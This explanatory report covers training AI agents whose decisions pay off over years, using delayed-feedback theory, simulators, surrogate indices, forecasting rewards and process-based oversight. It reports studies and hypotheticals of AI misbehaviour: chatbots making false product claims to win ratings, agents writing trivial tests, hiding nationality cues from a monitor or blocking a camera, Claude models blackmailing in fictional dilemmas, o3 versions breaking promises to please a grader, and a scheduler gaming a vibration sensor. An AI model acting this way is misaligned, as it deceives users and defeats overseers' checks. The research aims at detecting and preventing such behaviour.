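Jiang and colleagues report that trainers who reward language models only for final outcomes typically set the discount factor to 1. This gives every consequence within a run full weight, but the runs are short, and training ignores anything that happens after they end. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on "extremely long-horizon" tasks, which can take more than 12 hours. Training on complete runs was infeasible, so they began with short time limits and raised them in stages. A run of that length can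 simulate years, but only if the agent makes few enough decisions per simulated year.

### What delay costs a learner

Theorists have separately studied how much delay hurts performance in online learning, where a program makes a series of decisions and learns from results as they arrive. The program's regret is the gap between its total reward and what the best fixed rule, chosen in hindsight, would have received.

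Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that the effect of delay on regret depends on how stable the world is. If every outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, delay adds an amount roughly proportional to the largest number of results outstanding at once. If outcomes can follow any pattern, delay multiplies the regret.

Their method for the harder case runs many copies of an ordinary learning program. Each copy makes a decision and waits for the result before making another. With 7,200 orders outstanding, the parts buyer would need 7,201 copies, each placing one order every three years.

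Suppose that without delay the program's regret after n decisions would be √n, and that each order can lose at most one point. Leaving out constant factors, its regret after ten years, or 24,000 orders, would be:

| Situation | Calculation | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | √24,000 | 155 |
| Three-year delay, stable world | 155 + 7,200 | 7,355 |
| Three-year delay, any pattern | √(7,201 × 24,000) | 13,100 |

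If the world is stable, the agent incurs the extra 7,200 only once, in its first three years, but if the world keeps changing, it keeps adding to that total. Most plants probably fall somewhere in between. Joulani and colleagues do not know whether their bound for a changing world is the best possible, so the figure for that case may be too pessimistic.

The theory optimistically assumes that every result arrives labelled with the decision that produced it. A real buyer has to wait for results and also work out which decisions produced them.

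*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) turns learning from delayed feedback into a problem with immediate feedback in which the program is penalized for changing its decisions. Intuitively, results from three years ago are more useful if the rule that produced them has barely changed since. The parts buyer has a similar reason to revise its ordering rule gradually.

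### Restarting from archived mornings

Bansal and colleagues trained an agent in SMB Bench, their simulated produce wholesaler, by restoring earlier situations exactly. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights. They took training data from four of the six businesses, used the fifth to choose instructions and settings, and kept the sixth for a final test.

Two simpler approaches had failed. The first rewarded the agent for good orders of a single product, onions, and judged each morning separately. The agent's scores rose but its profit over the full quarter fell, because products share trucks, storage and cash.

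The second approach was to copy better buyers. Bansal and colleagues collected 65,235 tool calls (commands such as database queries and purchase orders) from 44 highly profitable runs by stronger models, and trained an older model, Qwen3.6-35B, to reproduce those calls. The training made it much better at predicting the recorded commands. But when it took over from 24 saved states, each from the morning of day 60, 17 of its runs ended early because of its own errors, usually a command in the wrong format. None of the 24 did better than the archived run it continued.

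This is probably because the archives contain the commands but not the private reasoning behind them. The copy learned to issue commands at the stronger models' pace without the reasoning that kept track of them. If each command has a 0.1% chance of a slip that ends the run, 1,000 commands have a 63% chance of ending it. The seven runs that finished earned $1,284 more than the same model without this training, but the standard error was $1,763, so it is unclear whether the copy had learned anything about buying.

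The method that worked better has four steps:

1. Choose a stronger model's archived run and a morning between day 60 and day 85. Replay everything before that morning, so that the stock, cash and customers are exactly as they were.
2. Let the model in training run the business from there to the end of the quarter, four times. The same random events, such as late trucks, lie ahead in all four runs and in the archived one.
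3. Give a run a reward of 1 if it finishes without a fatal error and with more profit than the archived run. Otherwise, give it 0.
4. Reinforce the decisions in each run in proportion to (its reward − the average reward of the four) ÷ the average reward.

If only one of the four runs wins, its decisions get a weight of +3 and the decisions in the other three get −1. If all four win or all four lose, the model learns nothing from that morning.

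In one example, the archived run lost $3,632 over the quarter. Two of the new runs bought 1,364 kg and 956 kg of produce in their first three days and finished $907 and $748 better than the archived run. The other two bought about 650 kg each. One withdrew its cover for customers, the other ran out of cash, and they finished $94 and $105 worse. Training consisted of 64 runs from 16 mornings, and half of those mornings produced both wins and losses.

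### One bit or dollars

Bansal and colleagues also tried rewarding profit in dollars, scoring each run by its own profit minus the average of the other three. Runs that crashed caused trouble, because each counted as a loss of $65,000. Suppose one run crashes and the other three lose $20,000 each. In thousands of dollars, each survivor scores

−20 − (−20 − 20 − 65)/3 = +15.

The training then strongly reinforces three bad quarters because a fourth was worse. With the one-bit reward, if the archived run had done better than all four runs, they would all score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

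On the same starting mornings, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69% with dollar rewards, while it stayed at 94% or above with the one-bit reward. The model trained on dollar rewards also wrote longer and longer outputs, which made it more likely to exceed the length limit. The two methods also use different formulas, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the one-bit reward. A smaller penalty for crashing might have solved much of the problem too.

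Deferring the compressor's overhaul by a year comes out ahead about 91 times in 100 but loses $12,000 on average. A one-bit reward, which counts every win equally, would teach the overhaul scheduler to defer anyway. A trainer could avoid this by running each choice through many possible futures and rewarding the one with the better average. It would take about 550 futures to distinguish a $12,000 loss from chance.

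### What the training changed

In the final test, the trained and untrained versions each ran the sixth business for 12 quarters, with the same instructions.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals of customer protection per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters losing more than $10,000 | 25% | 8% |
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Recognition that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

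The profit gain was $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133. If training had made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about one time in five. The fall in large losses is also less impressive than it looks in percentage terms, because the number of quarters with such losses only fell from three to one.

The change in behaviour is clearer. In its worst quarter, the untrained model drew the wrong conclusion from a single onion order, withdrew protection 31 times in two days and lost $13,913. The trained model was much steadier, although it recognized hidden demand no more often. This suggests that practice helped the model apply its existing knowledge but added little to it.

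Both versions of the model had instructions to cover every customer from the first day, a rule the researchers had drawn from the training businesses' records, so the model did not discover for itself that protecting customers is profitable. On the fifth business, the untrained version earned more than the trained one in the quarters it completed.

The business still lost money, mainly because the trained model let stock run too low. It held 0.89 days of stock on average, while suppliers took 1.32 days to deliver. As a result, it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases. GPT-6 Astra, which made a profit of $1,969 on the same business, spent $4,190. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a stock limit in their own instructions was partly to blame. The training may also have started too late in the quarter, since a model that always takes over on day 60 or later never practises building up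 stock in the early weeks. The Beer Game training gave a much clearer gain, but in a far simpler business.

### Rating advice in hindsight

Simulated outcomes can also help the people who rate an agent's work. Developers often train language models on human ratings, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters who judge advice as soon as they have read it have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence their guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this teaches a model to raise people's hopes.

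In an alternative method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, raters see a simulated outcome before they give feedback. The simulator can run without access to what the model said, so persuasive wording doesn't improve the simulated outcome.

The main test of the idea used a shopping chatbot. A customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three televisions or none. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. A larger language model played the customer during training. Some chatbots learned from ratings the customer gave right after the conversation, and others from ratings the customer gave after finding out whether the purchase met the need.

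A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,600 when $1,200 would have been enough scored 0.75. In one test, training on immediate ratings produced an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' average score was −0.71. Training on ratings given with hindsight produced a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher average score, 0.18. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution.

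Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try chatbots of both kinds in ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with the two chatbots until they learned how their purchases had turned out. Similarly, a manager who rates a buyer's orders on the day the buyer places them might fail to tell a good buyer from a bad one.

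The task was much easier to simulate than a slow decision in a plant. The outcome depended only on whether the product had the required feature, and participants chose from a few set questions with prepared answers. Liang and colleagues accept that longer processes with several stages will need more elaborate simulation.

Raters also need to see far enough ahead. The bound in *RLHS* implies that N days of outcomes can leave out up to γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference between two policies, where γ is the daily discount factor. If γ is 0.9998, a year of outcomes could leave out up to 93%. In the ten-year parts purchase, for example, a rater shown only five simulated years would probably prefer the order that was far too small.

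Two papers extend the argument beyond shopping. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that training on immediate satisfaction may miss slow harms, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. *Position* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes, which are hard to turn into frequent training signals.

Several related methods have a model reassess an action after seeing what followed. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself to judge how much each step contributed to the outcome. This improved the success rate by 7.7% on a shopping benchmark and 13.8% on a household-task benchmark, compared with a standard method that uses only final outcomes. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Environmental Feedback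 Modeling Matters* (2026) rescore a recorded action with its consequence visible. But the consequences come almost at once. In one example, the agent takes an apple from a cabinet and then learns that it is holding the apple.

*ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events instead of moments. After each simulated day, the agent can receive a note of its past commitments, how they turned out and how many false alarms it raised. Real records avoid a simulator's mistakes, but they can't show what would have happened if someone had placed a different order. Simulations of people's lives are also still short. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) report one that ran for 60 days, about a twentieth of a three-year lead time.

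### Learning the simulator's mistakes

The main objection to this training is that an agent that learns to do well in the simulator may not do well in the plant. The agent can benefit from a simulator's error without having caused it, even though Liang and colleagues are right that it has no incentive to distort a simulator that never receives its advice. For example, if the simulator underestimates wear, deferring an overhaul will look good even to a careful rater.

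Looking further ahead can make this worse. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, had a program estimate a model of a small decision problem from limited data, plan in that model, and carry out the plan in the real problem. As they raised the discount factor, results in the model kept improving, while real results improved up to a point and then got worse. With more data, the program could usefully look further ahead.

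*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies the same problem and considers a shorter planning horizon as a remedy. With a shorter horizon, the agent here would ignore the late consequences it is supposed to learn about, so the company has to improve the simulator or make the agent less dependent on any one version of it.

One way is to train in several different simulators. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) does something similar to simulate chatbot users. It builds several simulators on different language models, compares the simulated users' behaviour with the real users', and uses the mismatches to improve each user's description.

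Training on a variety of simulators would help with the compressor, whose overhaul the agent learned to defer when the simulator understated wear. If just 7% of the training runs used the true rate of wear, deferring the overhaul would on average lose more than it saved in interest, and the agent would learn to overhaul on time. Overhauling on time would waste only about $2,400 if the compressor did wear slowly. But variety helps only if some of the simulators are roughly right. If they all leave out the bad batch of oil that could ruin forty machines at once, the agent will never learn to guard against it.

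The company should also check the simulator against historical records. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes such a check for a simulator of people in an exercise program. For each of 28 participants, the researchers compared real measurements with the range that should contain 95% of simulated ones. On three measures of engagement, such as whether people wore their activity trackers, an average of 97.7% of the real measurements fell within that range. But the simulator had to cover 36 weeks, which was longer than the trial that produced the records. The researchers could check whether it remained stable in the extra weeks, but they had no records to show whether it was accurate.

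Maintenance records have the same limitation. If a company has always overhauled its compressors at year 5, it has no records of compressors that ran longer without an overhaul. The true failure curve predicts 4.7 failures among 40 compressors in the first five years, and so does a model with a constant hazard rate of 2.5% a year. Only the timing of those few failures could distinguish the two. In year 6, the true risk is 8.7%, but the constant model still predicts 2.5%, so an agent trained on it would never overhaul a compressor.

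Short-term accuracy is a poor way to choose a simulator for long-term predictions. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned simulator on a navigation task, and the one that best predicted the next step was the worst for long-range planning. This is limited evidence, but a company can easily run a more relevant test by fitting the simulator to older records and checking whether it predicts total failures over the most recent five years.

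A simulator's confidence can't replace checking its predictions against actual outcomes. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues that a model's uncertainty can be a misleading sign of risk when the outcome depends on something hidden from the model, and recommends checking any warning signal against actual outcomes too.

Rare events may be missing from the records. Forty compressors observed for five years give 200 machine-years of data. If each machine has a 1-in-500 chance of a major accident in a year, there is a 67% chance that the records contain none. At $20m per accident, the expected cost is $40,000 per machine per year, more than the $33,000 that overhauls and ordinary failures cost together on the best schedule. A simulator fitted only to those records would omit the largest cost. The designers would have to add it using accident reports from other companies.

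Once the agent is deployed, an error in the deterioration model can take years to show. Suppose eight compressors come due each year and the agent defers all of them. At the true risk, there is a 48% chance that all eight get through the year, which would seem to confirm the simulator.

The agent's own decisions can also hide a mistake in a demand model. An agent trained on the storeroom's censored records would cut the stock, and the next records would show even lower demand. If the company updates the simulator with those records, the simulator will predict recorded demand more accurately but true demand less accurately.

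## Training on early indicators and on the quality of reasoning

A company without a simulator it trusts can still reward an agent long before the real outcome arrives. It has to base the reward on a substitute, such as a measurement taken a few months after the decision, a forecast that someone can soon score, or an expert's opinion of the decision. Any of these can be favorable when the eventual outcome is bad, and an agent trained on one will tend to find decisions that score well but turn out badly.

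### Predicting the late outcome from early readings

An early indicator is something measurable soon that people use to predict the late outcome. Statisticians call it a surrogate. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several of them into one prediction, the surrogate index. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) restates it, slightly simplified here,

surrogate index = E[Y | S, X],

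where Y is the late outcome, S the early indicators and X the facts available before the decision. In words, it is the average outcome among past cases that looked the same at this stage. The estimated effect of a change is the average index with the change minus the average index without it.

Suppose a company wants to know which of two contractors does better overhauls, so it assigns its compressors to them at random. Its old records show how often machines failed within five years, grouped by their vibration three months after an overhaul.

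| Vibration after three months | Failed within five years, in old records | Share of contractor A's machines | Share of contractor B's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 70% | 50% |
| Medium | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| High | 30% | 10% | 20% |

The index is 9.6% for contractor A and 12.6% for contractor B. A failure costs $500,000, so an overhaul by A is worth about $15,000 more than one by B, and the company knows this after three months instead of five years.

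Besides random assignment, the method requires two assumptions. Surrogacy means that once the company knows a machine's vibration, also knowing which contractor did the work doesn't help it predict failure. Comparability means that the relationship between vibration and failure is the same in the new machines as in the old records.

The index worked well in a large test at Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used experiments that randomly gave users different versions of a recommendation algorithm. It compared each version's measured effect over 63 days with a prediction from the first 14. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% were also winners after 63 days, and none proved significantly harmful. The index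 identified 65% of all the winners.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the versions had no clear effect after 63 days, so a rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have agreed that often. The indicator was also an early part of the outcome, since the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. And the period predicted was only four and a half times as long as the period of data used. At that ratio, predicting a three-year result would take eight months of data.

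Shorter tests let Netflix run up to four times as many, which makes up for missing a third of its winners. A company making one final purchase of a part can't make up for a mistake with more attempts.

An index seems to work better than rewarding the raw early numbers. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for choosing which customers to target and judged them by revenue over 18 months. A policy trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat what the firm was already doing. After the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from the real 18-month effect.

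### When the indicator improves and the outcome gets worse

A well-known failure of an early indicator comes from medicine. Heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled survivors whose extra beats had already been suppressed by such a drug, then gave some the drug and others a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

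The extra beats predicted death, but the drugs also affected the heart in a way that the count of extra beats did not capture, which violates surrogacy. A larger set of old records would not have revealed this, because the patients in them weren't taking the drugs.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, says that effects on online platforms rarely switch between positive and negative over time. The exceptions it lists include changes to the quality of what users see. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait for a randomly chosen group of users, the group was more active after a month by most measures but less active after two years. Deferring maintenance also brings the gain first and the damage later, so an agent that schedules overhauls may not be able to rely on the general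 finding.

Hidden causes can also make an index misleading. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that if something unrecorded affects both the indicator and the outcome, the index will overstate the benefit of improving the indicator. For example, careful operators may both keep vibration low and change the oil on time, so an index built from their records would attribute the benefit of the oil changes to low vibration. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora in which many methods that relied on ordinary records gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

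### A reading the agent can lower

Using an agent creates a problem that did not arise in CAST, because the agent can search for ways to improve the indicator. Suppose a company pays the agent that schedules overhauls for reductions in the index above. One compressor has high vibration, which implies a 30% chance of failure. The agent could have it overhauled for $100,000, bringing the vibration reading down to low. The index would fall by 24 percentage points, worth $120,000, so the agent would earn $20,000 after costs.

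The agent could also have a technician move the sensor to a stiffer part of the casing, or take the reading while the compressor runs slowly. The index falls by the same 24 points and the agent earns nearly the whole $120,000, but the machine's real chance of failure is still 30%. The plant is worse off than if it had no index, because a trigger that depends on vibration will no longer go off.

This can happen without bad intent, because the agent may simply try several kinds of work order during training and repeat those that were rewarded. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe the underlying mistake in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. People often write rewards that mix what they want for itself with what they think will bring it about. The company wants compressors that run, and it values low vibration only as a sign of that.

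The workshop's experts called this problem "metric gaming". For example, past experiments might show that users who return on day seven tend to stay, so a team sends everyone a notification every seven days. More users then return on day seven, but returning that day no longer predicts that they will stay.

A company can make the trick harder to learn. Someone other than the agent should choose where and how to take the reading. The index should include measurements that are hard to improve together without a repair, such as metal particles in the oil, discharge temperature and power used per unit of gas. The trainer should also keep one good measurement out of the reward. If that measurement is metal in the oil, and it keeps rising while vibration falls, the agent has probably found a shortcut.

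These methods still require checks against real outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating an index requires at least some long experiments, and that even a few provide a lot of information. Technicians could open a few randomly chosen compressors each year and measure the wear directly. This would show within about a year whether low readings still indicate sound machines under the agent's policy, though not how every kind of fault develops.

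### Forecasts that someone can soon score

An agent can also earn rewards for accurate forecasts. The reward should use a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it really thinks is right. The most common is the Brier score, a penalty equal to

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an agent thinks an event has a 30% chance, its average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 30%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting zero.

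The trainer of an agent that buys parts could ask it to forecast events a few weeks away, such as whether a supplier will confirm a delivery date by the end of the month. The outcomes are known soon enough to train on, and they come from the real world rather than a simulator. The agent shouldn't be able to influence the events it forecasts. Otherwise it could forecast a late delivery and then make the forecast come true by sending the paperwork late.

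This kind of training works for short-term questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on questions like those people bet on in prediction markets. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of OpenAI's much larger o1, and better calibrated, meaning that events it gave a 20% chance happened closer to 20% of the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained another small model on questions drawn from the news. Its calibration also improved on standard benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

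That is evidence of transfer between subjects, but not of transfer from weeks to years. An agent can be perfectly calibrated over four weeks and badly wrong over three years. The compressor in the maintenance example has a hazard rate of 7.5% a year at age five, so its chance of failing in the next four weeks is about 0.6%. An agent that has learned this four-week figure exactly, and assumes that the hazard rate stays the same, will estimate a 20% chance of failure over three years. The true figure is 32%, because the hazard rate rises as the machine wears out.

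Short-term questions about failures would also take a long time to reveal the mistake, because forty such compressors produce only about one failure every four months. It would be better to ask about wear, such as how much clearance a bearing will have at the next inspection, since an agent that learns to predict the rate of wear will also need that skill for year three.

The choice of scoring rule matters for rare events. If the true chance of a failure is 8.7% and the agent reports 2%, the Brier score adds an average penalty of 0.0045. It adds the same penalty for reporting 50% when the truth is 56.7%, although the first error could cost a company far more. A logarithmic score is proper, as the Brier score is, but it penalizes the first error about seven times as heavily as the second.

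A good forecaster can still make bad decisions, as the agents in SMB Bench did when they stocked far less than they had forecast. Rewarding forecasts alone would not correct that habit.

### Rewarding the decision instead of the result

Process-based feedback rewards an agent for how it reasoned and decided, before anyone knows the outcome. For example, someone reviewing a parts order might check that the agent counted the stock already on order, adjusted its demand records for times when parts were out of stock, and tested how the order would turn out if its estimate of average demand were wrong, then reward the agent the same day.

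Google DeepMind researchers developed one version of this for a different purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses an early action to set up an undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and the rewards that follow. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits it with

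immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later. What happens afterwards has no effect on the score. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance. Charging the overhaul scheduler $43,000 on the day it defers an overhaul is a simple approval of this kind, with a formula in place of a person.

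Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- A language model wrote test cases for a programming task, then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made its code easy to pass. With MONA it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.
- A language model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor noticed nothing. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the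 decisions.
- In a grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The overseer in the grid world also didn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers added random noise to the approvals, the agent performed less consistently. But even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon long enough for the agent to do the job but too short for it to learn the trick.

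A mistaken overseer is a harder problem than random noise, because noise averages out over many decisions while the overseer makes the same error every time. Suppose the overseer thinks that a one-year deferral carries a 2% risk of failure, when the true risk is 8.7%. With the $31,000 benefit of deferral worked out earlier, the overseer will value the deferral at $21,000, although it actually loses $12,000. The agent will learn to defer, and nothing in its training will correct it. At Torrance, ExxonMobil's own reviewers had listed only financial consequences for the failures that led to the explosion. An agent trained on their approval would have learned to list only financial consequences too.

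MONA agents can look ahead only about as far as their overseers can. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could put much more effort into an approval than a quick rating takes, and could even consult a prediction market or commission research. That would be too slow for each of 2,400 orders a year, but a company could do it for a few hundred training examples.

The MONA paper warns against basing approvals on outcomes. When a fixed copy of the loan model finished each case and the result served as the approval, the hidden signals about nationality came back. For the same reason, the paper criticizes feedback given in hindsight, which Liang and colleagues recommend for shopping advice. But Liang and colleagues are worried about a different agent, a chatbot that wins good ratings with false hopes. That takes only one step, and MONA does not prevent it. A plant could compromise by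 letting the overseer study simulated outcomes of deferrals in general, then judge the agent's particular deferral without simulating it.

Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because it gives up useful information from outcomes to guard against strategies that current agents are unlikely to hide successfully. It gives up less when outcomes take years, since they will not arrive in time for training anyway. But the agent still has an incentive to impress the reviewer, and if the reviewer rewards well-argued decision records, the agent may learn to write excellent records for poor orders. The reviewer should therefore recalculate at least some orders from the raw data before reading the agent's explanation.

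### Teaching the reasons

Instead of scoring an agent's reasoning, a trainer can show it good reasoning to learn from. Some Claude models, when placed in fictional dilemmas, would blackmail an engineer or sabotage research to reach a goal. To correct this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4 (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). They found that showing the model good reasoning worked much better than showing it good actions alone.

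| Training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of such examples | about 1% |

A quite different training set worked as well as the largest one, despite being 28 times smaller, and the resulting model did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. In this set, a person faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice without having to act. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its published principles, the rate went back up to 19%.

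For a parts buyer, a plain demonstration would be "order 138 units". A demonstration with reasons would add that a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, so the order will probably leave parts on the shelf after ten years, and that these leftovers will not mean the order was too large. An agent that has learned the reasons could work out how many to order when the costs are different, while one that has learned only the number might order 138 again.

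The knowing-doing gap in the simulated businesses is a reason to doubt this. But the most encouraging part of Anthropic's result is that practice in giving advice changed what the model did when it acted for itself. Bansal and colleagues also had little success when they trained a model to copy better buyers' commands without the reasoning behind them.

However, blackmail is clearly wrong when it happens, and Anthropic did not test decisions whose results take years to appear. The examples with reasons may also have been better in other ways, since the instructions used to produce them asked for honesty and respect for rules. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. A company that taught the scheduler the right reasons and then graded it on one year's spending should expect it to follow the grading over the reasons.

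### Whether fast skills carry over to slow decisions

All four methods rely on the hope that an agent can apply what it learns from tasks with quick results to tasks with slow ones. AI alignment researchers disagree about how far this hope is justified.

The optimistic argument is that people routinely pursue long-term aims without waiting years for feedback. An engineer who moves to a new industry can learn its aims from a conversation and pursue them sensibly. On this view, a model that understands how the world works does not need trial and error on every task either. If it understands wear, it can see why deferring maintenance is risky, and it has no particular reason to prefer whatever is easy to measure.

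Pessimists can accept most of this. Skill at planning over 100 days may well extend to 10,000 days, but so will the model's aims, and trainers chose between models by measuring quick results. If training selected a model that makes measurements look good, a longer horizon will give it more time to do that. On this view, extending a skill from short delays to long ones is a separate problem from extending it from measurable things to unmeasurable ones, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other.

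The parts buyer mainly needs the easier kind of transfer, because the company can eventually count the parts it used and the shortages it had. The overhaul scheduler needs more of the harder kind, because nobody directly observes how close a running compressor is to failing, and a company that overhauls on time never sees the failures it avoided.

OpenAI has reported that reinforcement learning on a small share of data about beneficial traits improved a model's behaviour well beyond that data. Like Anthropic's result, this shows good habits spreading to new situations, but neither result shows them lasting over longer delays. A company can run a modest test by training an agent on results that arrive within a month and checking its decisions against results at three, six and twelve months. If the agent's advantage shrinks steadily as the delay grows, the company should not count on any advantage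 at three years.

### Agents that learn to please the grader

Training can also teach a model to pursue whatever its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

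| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did whatever it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the models became more likely to side with the grader during training, while their choices between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

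These were research versions of o3, not the public release. The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect.

Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards if the trait tends to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model, where a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it went with good actions and rarer when it went with bad ones. Suppose an agent thinks about its grader in 10% of its runs, and those runs succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training weights both kinds of run by their success rates, the share of runs in which the agent thinks about its grader rises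 to 11.8% after one round and to about half after twelve.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common. A related toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This is plausible because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, unlike a habit suited to only one. If so, trainers face a trade-off, since using a variety of simulators is one of the better protections against any one simulator's mistakes.

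An agent like this would neglect whatever happens after the graded window. Suppose a company grades two schedulers on costs and readings over one year. One has learned to keep the compressors running cheaply, and the other has learned to satisfy the grader. They make the same decisions wherever the grader would notice a difference, so their scores are identical. But a breakdown in year three lowers neither score. The first agent still has a reason to prevent it, while the second will accept it for any saving in the first year. Højmark and colleagues similarly expect reward-seeking to do most harm where oversight is absent, because the approval the model was pursuing no longer exists there.

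An agent can neglect year three without thinking about a grader. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn reward. A scheduler that defers maintenance out of habit, because deferring scored well, is reward-hacking without reward-seeking. The reverse happens when a scheduler overhauls a machine on time because it expects an inspection. Its behaviour looks perfect until it learns that nobody will inspect the machine.

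A short window has one advantage. In a discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant argues that training will encourage devious plans only if they earn reward before the window closes, and windows are still short. The other side replies that a model may still acquire long-term aims by accident. For the overhaul scheduler, the short window is the more immediate danger.

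Penalizing the scheduler on the day it defers an overhaul would give even an agent that cares only about its score a reason to overhaul on time. But the penalty is only as accurate as the failure rate estimate it is based on, and such an agent would have good reason to lower that estimate. The person who sets the failure rate should therefore not rely on figures that the agent supplies.

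## Evaluating decisions before their outcomes are known

A company has to decide how much authority to give an agent long before it can see the results of decisions that take years to succeed or fail. Six tests, run roughly in the order below, can help. A poor agent could pass any one of them, so a company needs several.

### Why waiting for results is not enough

Suppose that 2% of one agent's overhaul decisions lead to a failure within five years, compared with 4% of another's. To tell the two apart, the company needs about this many decisions from each:

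(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

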